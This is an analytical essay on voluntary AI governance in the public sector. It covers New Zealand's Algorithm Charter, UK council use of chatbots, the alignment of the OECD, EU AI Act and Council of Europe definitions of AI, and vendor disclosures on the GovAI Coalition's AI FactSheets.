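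The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), one of the 29 signatories, shows how little signing can constrain an agency. In 2025 an internal AI council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible AI use. Staff from six units worked on it, and a consultation drew almost 90 submissions, some about risk assessment and Māori control over Māori data. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reports that the ministry dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling its staff. It wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing technology oversight.

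That same month, seven people at MBIE tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters. Copilot made things up, and at the review stage most staff accepted its first draft or made only minor edits. The assessment report still described human review as robust. MBIE has since started testing AI agents on the same correspondence.

The ministry may have a reasonable defence. Existing controls can cover a new tool, and the charter requires little of low-risk uses, which probably include drafting letters that a person then checks. But signatories also commit to "retain human oversight", and here the people checking the drafts were mostly approving them with little scrutiny. MBIE could abandon its own AI policy without breaking any commitment in the charter.

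Newer guidance is also voluntary. Under digital.govt.nz's *Public Service AI Framework*, part of the national AI strategy of July 2025, agencies are "encouraged" to align with its principles. The Spinoff's *The government is betting on AI. Has it done the maths?* reports that in May 2026 a minister rejected the idea of setting rules before the government expanded its use of AI. A commentary that month, the University of Auckland's *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people* (2026), compared New Zealand with New South Wales, where a committee reviews government AI under mandatory rules. It argued that New Zealand had no register, review committee or required impact checks. The New Zealand Government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, however, plans a central hub with AI registries.

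Inland Revenue, the tax department, still describes how it works with the charter's six commitments. For AI, however, the New Zealand Government account of the department's governance refers to guidance from the Government Chief Digital Officer and a 2024 Cabinet paper. Newer documents similarly replaced Dubai's toolkit in practice, though no one withdrew it.

### Guides that staff work around

The charter applies to organisations that chose to sign it, whereas most guidance involves no such choice and may not reach staff. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, studied this in UK local government. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 people, including council practitioners, policymakers and staff of non-profit organisations. Their case study was support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have legal duties and hold very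 sensitive records.

Central government had by then published three guides. The first, in 2024, told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into public AI tools. A fuller framework replaced it the same year, and an *AI Playbook* followed in 2025. Interviewees nonetheless described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting internal case notes into it. One estimated that a council had more than a thousand ChatGPT users a month.

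These findings are based on what interviewees reported. Nobody counted the case notes, and a thousand users might mostly have been rewording emails. Lyu and colleagues call their findings illustrative. The comparison with the national guides is also a little unfair to the guides, because council employees are not civil servants and the first document did not address them. Even so, the rule about confidential data is the simplest and easiest to follow in any of these guides, so it is significant that several interviewees independently raised breaches of it.

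The interviewees' explanations had little to do with bad faith. Staff had no formal training, so they taught themselves or copied colleagues. One interviewee described a council's policy as long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Another had seen that a policy did not necessarily change how people used the tools. In some places, caution made things worse because staff under pressure used an unsafe tool while managers delayed approving a safe one. More than one interviewee considered inertia the biggest risk.

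A penalty might not have fixed this. Pasting a child's records into a public chatbot can already breach data protection law, which carries fines, and staff apparently did it anyway. Interviewees valued the data protection and equality assessments connected with binding law as the main way to control such use, but councils varied widely in their capacity to carry them out. One interviewee said "doing best practice" was only for councils with enough capacity. Small councils also depend on a few suppliers, who respond slowly to requests for changes.

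In one near miss in the study, a social worker used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. The social worker checked it out of professional habit and caught the error, which could otherwise have led to the wrong care plan. MBIE's reviewers had the same instruction to check but mostly let the drafts through, though a letter from a minister is lower-stakes than a care plan.

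Lyu and colleagues recommend practical guardrails, such as role-specific training, simple rules on which data may go where, and examples of safe and unsafe use. New Zealand agencies had asked for much the same thing. Many singled out the examples in Stats NZ's implementation guidance as useful, and the Ministry of Social Development wrote its own guide for data scientists with worked examples of risks.

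### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them to, and that these structures can conflict with getting the work done. An organisation can meet outside expectations and still get its work done by adopting the structure but keeping daily work separate from it. Organisational sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. It can be stable because outsiders see the policy but rarely inspect the practice.

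*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In the first, people do not follow the policy. In the second, they follow it, but it has little connection to the result it is meant to produce. The councils' chatbot use is an example of the first. New Zealand's risk matrix may be an example of the second, because agencies did fill it in, yet most considered it simplistic and of limited use. More compliance would fix the first problem, but in the second it would raise agencies' costs with little effect on the result.

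Agencies can fail to keep their commitments without intending to. Some organisations adopt ethical language purely for show, which critics call ethics washing, but New Zealand's officials mostly seem to have meant what they signed. They lacked specialists who could measure bias, and they kept asking the same small group of Māori data experts for advice, often without paying them. The charter gave agencies more duties but no more staff. Outsiders cannot easily tell bad faith from a lack of staff, so a published commitment is poor evidence that an agency is sincere or that it does what it promised.

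If this account is right, the gap should narrow where someone outside the team reviews the work, or where the team has the time and skill to do it. The limited evidence fits this. Dubai's transport authority made the toolkit compulsory for its staff and accounted for most of the toolkit's early use. In New Zealand, where the assessment was optional and nobody had to publish it, no published example appeared.

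### Research on the toolkits themselves

The way toolkits are written may be part of the explanation. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits to examine who is meant to do the ethical work, and how. Many call for involving affected communities and a wide range of staff, but the support they provide is mostly technical and suits an individual developer or data scientist. The paper found little help with power inside organisations, for example for an employee whose manager wants to launch a system despite the employee's concerns.

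This is a serious omission for a public buyer. Guidance written for developers is of little use to a purchasing officer, who cannot retrain a vendor's model. The officer needs the authority to refuse a system, which AI reviewers in some of the US cities lacked and which Smart Dubai's self-assessment does not give to anyone.

Researchers have done little to test whether any toolkit changes the systems people build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss how to evaluate such tools. Most evaluations looked at usability, meaning whether people found a tool clear and convenient. Few looked at effectiveness, meaning whether the tool changed how AI was developed. A form can score well on usability and change nothing, especially if it is easy to fill in because it leaves out difficult questions. The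 lack of research on effectiveness is not evidence that toolkits fail.

In an early experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios involving ethical choices in software. They explicitly told one group to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, and compared that group's answers with those of a control group. They observed no effect.

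The result is a reason for caution about generic codes, but the study was narrow. Participants answered hypothetical questions after one brief exposure, without colleagues, deadlines or training. A code may also work more slowly, by shaping what a profession teaches. The study predates both the toolkits in this field and the generative AI that public bodies now use.

A later study was more encouraging. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave machine learning engineers a problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was created and what its limits are. Those engineers raised ethical problems sooner and more often. The sample was small, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it. Still, the contrast with the 2018 experiment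 makes sense, because a datasheet gives engineers new information about the data they are using, while a code gives a general instruction to be fair. A vendor disclosure form is more like a datasheet than a code.

Neither experiment involved officials buying a system, and no published field experiment appears to have compared public bodies that had a toolkit with similar bodies that did not. Stats NZ could have run one in New Zealand by giving its impact assessment to half of the signatories a year before the rest, then counting how many systems each group altered or dropped. The result would have been rough, because there were only 29 signatories and they shared experience through a network, but it would have been better than asking officials afterwards what they thought had influenced them.

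### Awareness as an effect

A defender of voluntary commitments could reply that this standard is too high. On this view, a charter works by making senior people pay attention, so it has already achieved something if it gets a chief executive to consider the agency's algorithms, whatever happens to the forms.

The review gives real evidence that signing can change what agencies do. Some agencies reported that signing had made algorithms more visible to executives and given data teams a remit to raise concerns early, at the commissioning stage. Officials also used the charter when discussing staff and money with senior management. These effects are plausible because a junior analyst who is worried about a model can point to a page the chief executive signed, which is much easier than raising a personal objection. In Wong and colleagues' terms, the charter supplied a little of the organisational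 power that toolkits usually leave out.

Attention to a voluntary commitment fades unless somebody turns it into something more durable. By 2021 some agencies that had not signed the charter knew nothing about it, and the consultants suspected that the people Stats NZ had first approached had since moved on. MBIE is a harder case for defenders of voluntary commitments. Awareness there was widespread, with an AI council, a working group and about 90 submissions, but the policy still disappeared once the ministry decided that it wanted AI to be ordinary.

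By contrast, New Zealand Police commissioned a stocktake of their algorithms after signing the charter, published it, and used it to write a governance policy that refers specifically to the charter's commitments. In July 2024 they published a chapter of the Police Manual on trying out and adopting new technology, including AI. It is unclear how much the charter contributed to that chapter, because the police had their own reasons to be careful with public opinion. The chapter is an internal instruction, though, and will remain in the manual after the officers who remember signing the charter have left.

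## Does voluntary guidance create a shared language?

Governments can copy the words of a voluntary text without signing it, and this may be how such texts have had their widest influence. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the AI instruments that the negotiators took into account. Six of the seven entries are non-binding, including the OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the seventh is the EU's AI Act.

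The negotiators had practical reasons to borrow. Non-binding texts are free to copy and tend to come earlier than laws. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, five years before the EU finished its AI Act, so anyone drafting a law in between could start from an existing definition. Delegations probably also prefer words that their governments have already approved, because each new phrase invites new objections. A new definition of AI would have had to satisfy many parties, since the treaty talks included eleven observer states, among them the United States and Japan, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

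Another reason, unrelated to the quality of the copied texts, is that governments can easily agree on a definition when nothing depends on it. But to share a language, they must also interpret the terms and act on them in the same way. Disagreement is likely to start once a definition requires somebody to spend money or do more work.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The strongest evidence of a shared vocabulary is the definition of an AI system. The OECD put one into its 2019 principles, and its member countries approved a revision in November 2023. The OECD said it added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the principles cover generative AI. It removed "human-defined" before "objectives" because nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a system like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. It also replaced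 "real" environments with "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too.

The table compares both OECD versions with the definitions in the AI Act and the treaty.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
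| Operation | Makes outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect on physical or virtual environments | "Influencing" them ("real" instead of "physical") | "Can influence" them | "Can influence" them | "May influence" them |
| Autonomy | Systems are "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | Systems vary in it | The system is "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | Systems vary in it |
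| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | The system "may exhibit" it | Systems vary in it |

The definition in the Council of Europe's (2024) treaty differs from the OECD's 2023 text by little more than one verb. The AI Act differs more because it makes autonomy part of the definition, whereas the OECD covers it in a separate sentence about how systems differ. The Act also uses a phrase that the OECD removed in 2023 because it could suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time. This matters little in practice, since almost any system that produces an output without a person specifying it exactly has enough autonomy to qualify.

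A comparison of drafts suggests that the OECD's work influenced the Act. The 2021 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, called for a clear definition of AI systems that would give legal certainty and leave room for new technology. The matching sentence in the final text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), adds that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The Council of Europe's report states more directly that its drafters took their definition from the OECD, partly because common terms would help countries apply several instruments coherently. They also borrowed the OECD's list of stages in the life of an AI system, from planning to retirement.

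The influence also went the other way. The OECD updated its definition before finishing its wider review of the principles, partly, it said, to align with rule-making in the EU and Japan. The treaty's explanatory report contrasts AI with software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons", a phrase that also appears in the Act's preamble and probably came from there. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, so to some extent the same governments were reaching agreement in both places. The OECD gave governments that already wanted to converge a place to do so, and did not have to win over opponents.

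### Two readings of one verb

The common wording became harder to apply once the EU had to decide which software its law covers. The European Commission explains its interpretation of the Act in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). These guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

Most of the difficulty comes from the verb "infers". The OECD explained it as something a system does in use, when it runs an input through a model to compute an output. An image classifier, for example, does this when it processes the pixels of a photograph. The Commission instead takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to how people build the system, using machine learning or encoded expert knowledge. It then excludes several kinds of software that seem to fit the OECD's explanation.

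The Commission excludes established methods such as linear and logistic regression, which estimate an outcome from a weighted sum of a few factors. It accepts that these methods can infer, but considers them no more than "basic data processing". It also excludes forecasts that only repeat an average, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, and some machine learning, such as when it only speeds up the cloud calculations in a weather model. One sign that a system should be excluded is that people have used it for many years. This is an odd criterion, because an old scoring formula can lead to an unfair decision about a benefit claimant as easily as a new one.

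Whether an electricity company's demand forecasting counts as AI under the Act depends on the method. The Commission counts a system as AI if it uses machine learning to predict consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and customers' behaviour, which presumably includes DEWA's load forecasting. A company that forecasts demand from last year's average has no AI system under the Act, although it and DEWA would describe the job in the same words.

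The EU has signed the treaty, as *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes, but it is unclear whether the treaty allows such a narrow reading. Its explanatory report lets countries specify the definition further in their own law "without limiting its scope". A critic could call the Commission's exclusions a limit on the scope, but the Commission could reply that it is only separating AI from simpler software, as the report does. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so it cannot settle the question.

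The OECD (2024) presents its memorandum on the definition of AI as an account of what counts as AI for the purposes of its own recommendation, and the Council of Europe limits its definition to its treaty. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, a glossary for human rights practitioners, draws on the treaty, the OECD's memorandum and the Commission's guidelines. All three define AI in nearly the same words, but a reader may get different answers about whether regression counts as AI, depending on which one they consult.

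The common wording is still useful. The OECD argues that a single definition lets different countries' rules work together, and this is plausible for a vendor. A company that sells in Canada and the EU can check its product against one list of elements and then look at the EU's exceptions, which is much easier than starting again with an unrelated definition.

### The EU expert group's seven requirements

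Principles have been harder to carry over into law than the definition. In 2018 the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements. The EU planned no AI law at the time. According to an introductory note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission changed course because the group had pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded obligations, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a blueprint for regulation in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021.

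In July 2020, the group published its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment with questions under the same seven headings. Organisations could therefore practise using the vocabulary before any of it became law. The table shows where each requirement ended up in the treaty and in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the uses the law treats as most dangerous short of a ban.

| Expert group's requirement | AI Act, high-risk systems | Council of Europe treaty |
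|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | Autonomy (Article 7) and oversight (Article 8) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reliability (Article 12) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (Article 10), with privacy mostly left to data protection law | Privacy and personal data (Article 11) |
| Transparency | Information for the organisation using the system (Article 13) | Transparency (Article 8) |
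| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own, but checks for bias in data (Article 10) | Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement, left to voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | Environment and employment mentioned only in the preamble |
| Accountability | Spread over documentation, logs and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) | Accountability and responsibility (Article 9) |

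Most of the list survived in some form, but neither text made societal and environmental well-being a requirement. The expert group's self-assessment had included questions about a system's effects on the environment, jobs and democracy. The omission is understandable, because these effects are hard to test in a single product and the treaty's remit is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the omitted topic is also the one that would have been hardest to enforce.

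The status of the list also changed. The expert group had called the seven items requirements, but in *Recital 27* of the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are "non-binding ethical principles", listed separately from the Act's binding requirements. Under another recital, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. So the group's vocabulary entered the law mostly as background.

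Some of the words that did make it into the articles have a narrower meaning there. For the expert group, transparency included explaining a system's decisions to the people they affect. Article 13 is about giving the organisation that uses the system enough information to interpret its output. Other articles require that people be told when they are dealing with AI, and give some of them a right to an explanation. In the UK's ATRS, the word refers to a record that anyone can read. A vendor that promises a city "transparency" could therefore mean an instruction manual, while residents might expect an explanation of their own case.

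### Adopting another body's instrument

Some governments have adopted a whole instrument, including its questions and format, rather than only some of its wording. The UAE did this with Dubai's guidelines and questionnaire, and Song reports that Dubai's AI Lab worked on the national guide with the UAE's AI office.

This is a fairly easy case, because the lab that wrote the original helped with the adaptation. Even so, an official in Dubai has to consult more than these two texts. Song's non-exhaustive list of related documents has six at national level and three at city level, including separate guides on deepfakes, generative AI and the adoption of AI in government services. Agencies that share a questionnaire could still take their terms from different guides.

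Estonia's use of ATRS is a harder test because the standard moved to another country and another language. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the Estonian government translated the standard and piloted it under a technology partnership with the UK. Translators would notice a vague term, because each field needs an Estonian equivalent that officials will understand. An agency that adopts the template also has to describe a tool and publish the description, whereas a country can adopt a principle of transparency without anybody having to publish anything.

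Evidence about the pilot is limited, however. The OECD says it gave insights into how the standard can work in other jurisdictions, but doesn't say how many Estonian records there are or whether agencies kept using the template. The pilot is therefore at the second level of evidence. The UK has also asked international experts to review the standard and is considering their recommendations for a future version. If the UK accepts changes that Estonia does not copy, the two countries will have similar forms with different fields.

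### Terms left undefined

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter did not define "algorithm". According to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, each draft had proposed a different scope. When Stats NZ published the charter, it acknowledged that letting agencies decide which tools the charter covered could allow them to avoid reasonable scrutiny of harmful algorithms.

Agencies struggled to decide what counted as an algorithm under New Zealand's charter, but the consultants who reviewed its first year sensibly advised against adding a technical definition and suggested listing examples of what to include and leave out. New Zealand had avoided a technical definition because even a rudimentary algorithm can do serious harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. Robodebt sent people false welfare debts after averaging their yearly income across fortnights. That is a fixed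 rule written by people, so it would fall outside the AI Act's definition and probably the treaty's. An official working under New Zealand's charter would have had to consider it as an algorithm with a potentially large impact.

A broad word covers more harm, but different agencies will apply it differently. A law does not automatically solve this problem. When New Zealand was preparing its charter, France was the only country it could find with legislation on algorithmic transparency, and French agencies were struggling to apply that law to their existing algorithms.

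Undefined principles are a bigger problem than undefined objects because there are so many of them. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that policies on responsible AI cover more than 30 distinct principles, with little consistency between documents. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of UK public sector organisations had fully put responsible AI into practice, and that even those used competing definitions. The count of principles may overstate the disagreement, since some are probably near-synonyms. Transparency, accountability and some form of fairness or equality appear as headings in Dubai's guidelines, the expert group's list, the treaty and the UK government's five principles, so a newcomer can recognise these topics in any of the four texts.

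The agreement weakens as the terms get closer to purchasing decisions. Lyu and colleagues' interviews found "no shared language" on error rates, on what counts as adequate assurance, or on what would have happened without the AI tool. These topics rarely came up in council discussions. Staff also found it hard to state the benefits in comparable terms, because AI tended to save hours rather than money that a council could cut from its budget. Lyu and colleagues conclude that councils were buying tools out of anxiety about falling behind, without rigorously comparing costs and benefits. The study is too small to show how common this is, but these councils still lacked such measures even though national principles had been available since 2023.

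### From common words to common action

Even when governments agree on a definition, it commits them to very little. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The treaty concerns systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it lets each country choose its own measures, which can be voluntary for private companies. The OECD's principles are recommendations.

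The OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe would all classify a machine-learning system that forecasts demand for a public electricity company as AI, but in most cases hardly any duties would follow. They would be less likely to agree on a simple points formula that a welfare agency uses to pick claimants for fraud checks. In the EU, the formula would probably not count as AI, so the high-risk rules would not apply. A New Zealand agency that had signed the charter would probably rate the formula high-risk, so every charter commitment would apply. A UK central government department would probably have to publish an ATRS record of it. International agreement on terms is therefore stronger for the forecasting system, which can do a resident little harm, than for the formula, which can start an investigation.

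On this evidence, voluntary guidance has been good at spreading terms and fairly good at spreading their general meaning, but it has rarely led different governments to do the same thing. Common action is more likely when the instrument sets out a specific task. Two agencies that both complete an ATRS record have described their tools under the same headings, even if they understand transparency differently. A council's purchasing officer also needs more specific help than a definition of AI, such as an agreed way to measure a product's error rate and a maximum rate to accept. The council staff in Lyu and colleagues' study had neither the measure nor the limit.

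## What do vendors disclose when disclosure is voluntary?

A council can ask a vendor for a product's error rate, but the vendor may not answer. In 2023, staff of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data and found them hesitant to say. Officials in other governments had the same experience, and San José suggested that they work together. The GovAI Coalition, which grew out of this, reports that about 50 agencies came to its first meeting in early November 2023.

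Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe an agency that was comparing bids for AI translation software when one vendor claimed that its accuracy figure was proprietary. Doty works for San José, so the account comes from an interested party, but it closely resembles the refusal that a city IT director described to Johnson and colleagues.

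By December 2023 the GovAI Coalition (2023) had more than 100 member agencies, serving about 100 million people, and was telling them that "together we have leverage". In a poll from its meeting that month, 9.1% had an AI policy in place and the rest were drafting or planning one, though the percentages fit a poll of as few as eleven people. By August 2025 the GovAI Coalition (2025) was reporting more than 850 member agencies. Its public list, in *Join the Coalition*, has just over 600, apparently because some members prefer not to appear, and ranges from New York City to a cemetery district in California. An agency joins by filling in a registration form, so these figures are evidence only for the first of the five levels, adoption.

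### The form and its registry

The AI FactSheet is the GovAI Coalition's main tool for getting information from vendors. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) compares it to the "nutrition facts" on packaged food. In the first part, the vendor describes the system's purpose, the type of model, the data used for training and testing, its performance and biases, and the conditions under which it performs poorly. The second part is a short impact assessment that covers monitoring, independent studies, accessibility for people with disabilities, and how an agency can report a problem.

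The usual count of 23 questions counts boxes, including, in an early edition, those for the vendor's and the system's names. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has one more box, on data protection. Many boxes contain several questions. Under "Training Data", for example, vendors have to explain how they trained the system, on what data, how often they add to it, and whether they obtained and licensed all of it legally. Under "Performance Metrics", they have to name their metrics, give current results and explain how a user can monitor them.

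FactSheets are harder to compare than food labels because vendors complete them in their own words and choose their own metrics and tests. A shopper can compare two cereals because both labels give calories in the same unit.

The GovAI Coalition's guide describes two ways to use the form. A procurement officer can require it during a purchase, and the official who reviews AI systems then checks whether the product meets the agency's needs. A vendor can also submit it unprompted to the coalition's registry, where staff of member agencies look for and compare products. An early edition of the form, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning that the answers might become public.

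Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) write in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, the main study of the FactSheet, that submitting one has in practice become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. The claim about joining was probably true for a time. In 2024, companies joined through the registry's intake form, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*, which included a pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for every AI system they intended to sell to government. That form has since closed, and the coalition's current membership page only encourages companies to submit a FactSheet. The claim about selling is too strong as a general statement, because the coalition made formal adoption optional for each agency from the start.

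Companies were slower to join in than governments. The coalition had aimed for 100 completed FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025 it had more than 50.

### Thirty-nine completed forms

Kuehnert and colleagues collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that are not public. They scored the FactSheets with a rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, had developed independently of the study. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information, and 3 means substantive information. Two researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They describe their initial agreement as high but give no figure.

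Vendors scored best on intended use and its limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Many clearly explained what a product was for, such as handling building permits or spotting run-down properties. Their answers on training data and performance were much weaker, as the table shows. The figures of 7 and 18 were calculated by subtraction from the others.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
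|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 forms, such as one for a system trained on data "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 forms, such as one that claims "high accuracy" without a figure |
| 2 | 10 forms, such as one for a chatbot trained on pages that its government customers had published | 18 forms, such as one that gives a precision of 79.5% without describing the test |
| 3 | 7 forms, such as one for a writing tool trained on a random, anonymised sample of its free users' text | None |

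The paper counts 22 forms with the lowest score where it discusses training data and evaluation together, but 21 where it discusses performance alone. Its figures are otherwise consistent, and the difference does not affect the findings. The zero in the last row, perhaps the most striking result, appears only in an appendix. It means that no vendor described its testing fully enough for a buyer to know what the vendor's figures meant.

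Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. A few named a specific one, such as word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognition system gets wrong. A company that names the right metric probably knows how to calculate it, so it either did not run the test or did not publish the result.

Even the vendors that gave numbers left out most of what a reader would need to interpret them. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so outsiders could not repeat them. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the test had 50 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, compared with about 88% to 92% if it had 1,000. If the company's staff wrote the questions, residents might ask harder ones.

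Vendors also disclosed little when asked about governance, meaning their own policies for responsible AI. Many left the answer blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was "in progress".

The early edition gave vendors a completed example to follow, for a fictitious company, adapted from an IBM sample for a system that classifies sounds. The example includes the name of a public dataset, an explanation of how the developers split it for training and testing, three performance figures and an acknowledgement that nobody has evaluated one likely bias. It gives more detail on performance than most of the real forms. But it also contains filler, including a statement that the system "has been tested in X,Y,Z conditions", and an answer about transit performance that evidently came from a different product.

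Two features of the study affect how far to trust these results. Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition, regularly attended its meetings with vendors, and did the research in partnership with its leaders. This could have made them lenient, but the scores are unflattering, so the risk of bias is greater in their more positive conclusions. The sample is also self-selected, since the vendors all chose to submit a public form to a group that promotes disclosure. Companies that stayed away might disclose even less, but some of the 39 may give fuller answers in private when a contract is at stake, which the forms cannot show.

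### Why vendors hold back

To find out why the answers were thin, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten public officials, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The vendors had at most 200 employees. A company like Microsoft, which has more lawyers and more bargaining power, might have different reasons.

Many vendors saw the form as advertising. The coalition had built a searchable registry to serve as a marketplace, so a FactSheet could be a customer's first contact with a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, and another wanted to show how its product differed from the competition. In the forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and offered "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Some officials wanted to read about benefits too. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming,"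 and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

This also affected how vendors understood the questions. When asked for performance metrics, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it does not measure whether the reports are accurate. Vendors reported different things under the same heading, so the coalition's form did not create a shared language on this question.

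Vendors also worried about competitors and the law. One said "everything's FOIAed", meaning anyone can obtain a company's written answers from a US government through a freedom of information request. Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies worried most, since they had few or no legal staff to tell them what they could safely disclose. The registry increased the risk because competitors could read many of the answers without making a request.

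A third obstacle was that vendors often did not have the information the form asked for. Many build their products on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and cannot find out what data that company used or how it was licensed, so they can't honestly answer the question about whether all training data was legally obtained. Several interviewees suggested changes to the form, such as a standard list of common models to choose from, because "everyone is using GPT".

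Dependence on another company's model accounts for many of the poor answers about training data, and secrecy accounts for missing details about methods, but neither explains the missing performance results well. A company can test its own chatbot whoever built the underlying model, and an error rate reveals nothing about how the product works. More likely, the vendor had no test results or thought they would put buyers off. The study cannot show which, and the difference matters because a company that has never tested its product needs help or a reason to start, while one that is hiding a bad result needs a buyer who insists on seeing it.

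Competition could lead vendors to publish their figures if buyers treated an empty box as a bad sign. The vendor with the best results would publish first, and the second-best would have to follow to avoid looking worse than it was. Most vendors in the study supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would set their products apart. But Kuehnert and colleagues do not describe any buyer rejecting a vendor over an empty box. Without that pressure, a frank answer can be a disadvantage. The vendor that gave its chatbot's precision as 79.5% also gave its target, 90%. To a hurried reader this looks worse than a competitor's "high accuracy", although it is more useful.

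### Can officials judge the answers?

Better answers would help only if somebody could interpret them. In the coalition's fictitious example, the sound classifier has a mean average precision of 0.357 and an area under the curve of 0.968. A perfect score on either measure is 1, so the same product looks poor by the first and excellent by the second. Area under the curve measures how reliably the system ranks a clip that contains a given sound above one that does not, which is fairly easy when most clips don't contain it. Mean average precision also reflects how many false alarms come with the correct detections, so a high score is much harder to get when the sound is rare. A purchasing officer without statistical training can't tell this from the form.

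Both vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to evaluate detailed technical answers. Agencies therefore often rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data. These certificates help officials judge a company's general practices, but no comparable certificate exists for a model's accuracy or bias, so officials have only the vendor's answers on those subjects.

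At the time of the study, the coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether a vendor had completed the form. They left each agency to judge the technical quality and accuracy of the answers, although the coalition could in theory interpret them once for all its members. A FactSheet could therefore enter the registry even if its answers were little more than advertising.

A lack of money is probably part of the reason. Five people from the City of San José ran the coalition's work in its first months, and working group members wrote the templates on top of their normal jobs. The city council has since voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the Packard Foundation granted $150,000 for the change. The city's chief information officer told the council that remaining a city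 initiative limited the coalition's ability to grow and raise money, according to Government Technology. More money could pay for technical reviewers. The coalition has also published a guide to AI metrics, which should help officials who know they need a metric but not which one.

Members have also discussed a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", which Kuehnert and colleagues asked about in their interviews. In one version, the coalition would score the quality of each FactSheet and award a badge with benefits. This would give vendors a reason to write more, but it would reward complete descriptions, and an agency could easily mistake the badge for a judgment of the product. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheets alone.

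### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheet useful, though for a less ambitious purpose than evaluation. Officials and vendors both described the form as a way to begin a working relationship in which better information could emerge later. A privacy specialist in a large city said one vendor felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer because it knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The agency and the vendor then improved the system together.

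Poor answers can be useful if somebody follows them up. One vendor, asked when its product performs badly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". An official can reply by describing the intended use and asking for results under those conditions. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through compulsory human review, and an official can then ask who reviews what and how often reviewers change the result. Without the form, an official in a small town might not have thought to raise either subject.

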